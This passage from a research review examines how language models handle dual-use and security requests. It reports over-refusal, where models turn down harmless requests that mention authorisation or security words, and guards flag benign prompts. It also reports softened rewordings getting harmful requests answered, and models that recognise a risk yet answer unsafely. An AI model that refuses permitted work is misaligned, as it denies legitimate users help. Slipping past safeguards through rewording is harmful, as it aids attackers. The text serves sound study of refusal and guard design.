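Saying that the work was authorised did not reduce refusals. The models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned permission, the competition or the defending team, and 11.6% of the rest. They refused half of the requests that combined such a claim with security wording.

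These differences may be exaggerated, because a program identified refusals by searching for set phrases. In a check of 200 replies, it labelled 100 as refusals, and judging by the published agreement figures, human reviewers disagreed with roughly 35 of those labels. One of the phrases was "potentially malicious", which a helpful answer about malware could easily contain. Such errors would be most common in replies to requests that use security wording.

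Campbell and colleagues also rewrote requests to remove the claims of authorisation, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This is better evidence than a comparison of different requests. But they describe rewriting the refused requests, and some of those might have been answered on a second try without any rewriting. When Jordan repeated harmless requests that models had refused, between 2% and 15% got a mixture of refusals and answers, depending on the model.

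The models seem to have refused requests that resembled harmful ones overall, rather than simply those containing forbidden words. A classifier that used a numerical summary of each request's meaning ranked a refused request above an answered one 83% of the time. A classifier that used only the security words and authorisation claims did so 57% of the time, barely better than chance.

Karne's rewrites, which kept a harmful aim fixed, showed the opposite error, in which softer wording got harmful requests answered. If a gate relies on how a request sounds, making it stricter will block more harmful requests but also refuse more harmless ones. To reduce both errors, the gate has to get better at predicting what a request would lead to.

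### Limiting the answer instead of refusing

For some requests, neither full help nor refusal is a good response. A dual-use request could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose, and often a general answer is safe but a detailed one is not. A model trained to choose between full help and refusal has to guess the user's purpose. Yuan and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 fully answered one such request but refused a more suspiciously worded request for the same information.

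OpenAI's safe completions approach rewards replies for being both helpful and safe, which shifts the judgement from the request to the answer. Under the revised policy, an answer about wrongdoing is unsafe if it would make a harmful act materially easier. For example, the model can give a broad overview of how car thieves operate, but not practical instructions. If the user openly states an intention to cause harm, the model should refuse to give even general information.

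The researchers compared a safe-completion model with a refusal-trained version that differed only in its safety training. On about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users, the safe-completion version was safer on dual-use requests and about as safe overall on the rest, though slightly less safe on openly malicious requests about wrongdoing. Human reviewers also compared the two versions' answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion answers safe, against 87% of the refusal-trained answers, and found the safe-completion answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

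The remaining failures also tended to be less serious. Among unsafe answers to questions about biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's could cause moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. However, these two models differ in much more than their safety training.

Part of the gain in helpfulness comes from the scoring method. On malicious requests, the automated helpfulness score rose by more than one point on a scale from 1 to 4. A plain refusal gets 1 and a reply offering safety education gets 2, so a model can score higher by refusing more constructively. More constructive refusals may be useful, but they are different from helping more people with legitimate work.

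### The same task with different intentions

*OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models adjust their help when the task stays the same but its stated purpose changes. Karne instead kept the purpose fixed and changed the wording. The test has 115 sets of prompts, each with a benign, a dual-use and a malicious version of one task, plus four paraphrases of the dual-use version. For example, the task might be to find the most important meetings in a shared office calendar. The benign user wants to avoid clashes with them, the dual-use request gives no reason, and the malicious user wants to cancel them to sabotage a project.

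GPT-5.4 wrote the prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked them, and four people reviewed the final sets. The prompts cover seven kinds of harm, including fraud and misuse of private data, and six kinds of help, such as explaining, planning and troubleshooting.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 also graded the answers, giving each a safety score *S* of 0 or 1 and a helpfulness score between 0 and 1. The researchers multiply the two scores, as in OpenAI's reward for safe completions, and call the product utility.

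The researchers also calculate "triplet safety", the share of sets in which a model answers all three versions safely:

$$\text{triplet safety} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i^{\text{benign}}\, S_i^{\text{dual-use}}\, S_i^{\text{malicious}}$$

*N* is the number of sets. A model that answers two of the three versions safely in every set has an average safety of 67% but a triplet safety of zero. A model that answers all three safely in two thirds of the sets, and none safely in the rest, scores 67% on both measures. GPT-5.4 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B had similar average safety, but GPT-5.4 had higher triplet safety.

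Across 20 models, average utility was 0.42, and the best model, GPT-5.4, reached 0.56. A score of 1 is unrealistic because a safe reply to a malicious request can rarely be very helpful. But when the researchers took the lower of the benign and dual-use scores in each set, the average was still only 0.44. Most of the loss on dual-use requests came from unsafe answers. When a model answered both the benign and dual-use requests safely, its utility was only 0.04 lower on the dual-use one.

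The kind of limited help mattered a great deal:

| Response to a dual-use request | Share of responses | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| General information on the original topic | 22% | 58% |
| Concrete help with a safer version of the task | 54% | 19% |
| Direct answer to the original request | 22% | 52% |

This is awkward for safe completions, since high-level guidance is one of the responses OpenAI trains its models to give. General answers can still reveal a useful mechanism or weak point. But models may have given general answers mainly to the riskiest requests, so the table doesn't prove that changing the type of answer would make the response safer.

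Small changes in wording also affected whether models answered safely. Across sets of reworded dual-use requests, models answered every phrasing safely in 53% of sets, every phrasing unsafely in 21%, and gave a mixture in 25%. Some of that variation may be random, because many models ran with settings that can produce different answers to identical prompts.

When a model answered a dual-use request unsafely, Uppaal and colleagues showed it the request again and asked what kind of response would be appropriate. If it chose unrestricted help, they counted a failure to detect the risk. If it chose limited help or refusal, it could evidently recognise the risk but had not acted on it. Both failures were common, and GPT-5.4's were more often of the second kind. Training GPT-5.4 to recognise more risks would therefore help less than making its answers consistent with its own assessment of what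 is appropriate.

The grader may have missed some harm. In a check of one model's answers to 120 prompts, the grader scored the harm in dual-use answers an average of 0.71 points lower than human reviewers did, on a scale from 0 to 3.

### Guards that write down the user's intent

A guard model could learn to infer the purpose of a request before judging it. For *Paved with True Intents*, six university students read 1,275 difficult prompts, described in one sentence what each user wanted, and labelled the prompt safe or harmful. The researchers then trained two versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, one that gave only the label and one that wrote the intent first.

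They scored the guards with F1, which combines precision *P*, the share of flagged prompts that are harmful, and recall *R*, the share of harmful prompts that the guard flags:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

F1 penalises over-flagging, though less than *J* does. If half the prompts are harmful, a guard that flags everything still gets an F1 of 0.67.

Writing the intent first raised F1 from 0.668 to 0.750 on two sets of prompts from other sources. The researchers also used these sets to choose the training settings, so both scores may be somewhat inflated, but a gain this large suggests the extra step helped.

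A second experiment tested whether the written intent has to be accurate. It used reinforcement learning to train two guards that wrote an intent before the label. The first guard's reward depended only on giving the right label in the right format, while the second's also depended on how well its intent matched the human description. Over five benchmarks, the first averaged 0.818 and the second 0.836. The second guard's reward also depended on the length of the description, so accuracy may not explain the whole gain.

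The guard's F1 rose from 0.904 to 0.958 on XSTest and from 0.685 to 0.743 on a set of real user conversations, but fell on two other benchmarks. An earlier version sometimes understood a request and correctly described its harmless aim, but flagged it anyway, apparently because of an alarming word. Rewarding the guard for correct labels and intents fixed some of these cases.

### When users lie about their intent

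The obvious objection is that anyone can claim a good reason. If a model gives more help to people who say they are defending a network, attackers will say so too. Campbell and colleagues suspect this is why claims of authorisation backfired, since models may have learned to associate them with attempts at deception.

A model can reasonably be more suspicious of users who claim to be authorised. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 users are malicious, and that 60 of the malicious users and 990 of the 9,900 honest ones make this claim. Then 5.7% of the users who make the claim are malicious, compared with 1% of all users. The claim is therefore evidence of bad intent, but a model that refused everyone who made it would be unfair to the 94% who are honest.

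A model can judge the answer instead of the person asking, as safe completions do. If an answer would be acceptable whoever received it, users gain nothing by lying to get it. But the model also withholds details that honest experts need. *OpenSafeIntent* partly follows the same principle, because even an answer to the benign version scores zero if the grader finds it unsafe.

A model can also give a stated harmful aim more weight than a stated good aim, which is weak evidence of intent. People have little reason to pretend that they want to cause harm, so a statement that they do is strong evidence. OpenAI's policy of refusing even general information to someone who announces a harmful plan is consistent with this.

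Guards can judge a request by what it would accomplish rather than by what the user claims. The students who labelled prompts for *Paved with True Intents* were told to describe the underlying goal, not the story around it. Training guards to prefer these descriptions over misleading ones helped them see through some cover stories. But about 30% of the simplest intent-writing guard's errors persisted under all three more advanced methods, many of them on disguised or dual-use requests. People also find such cases hard, and the students' labels agreed only moderately with one another.

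When work requires dangerous detail, the most reliable approach is to check permission outside the conversation. Campbell and colleagues point out that real security teams have explicit, auditable roles, which a system could check instead of relying on what a user types. In the calendar example, a confirmation from Ben's own account is much harder to fake than Ana's statement that he has agreed.
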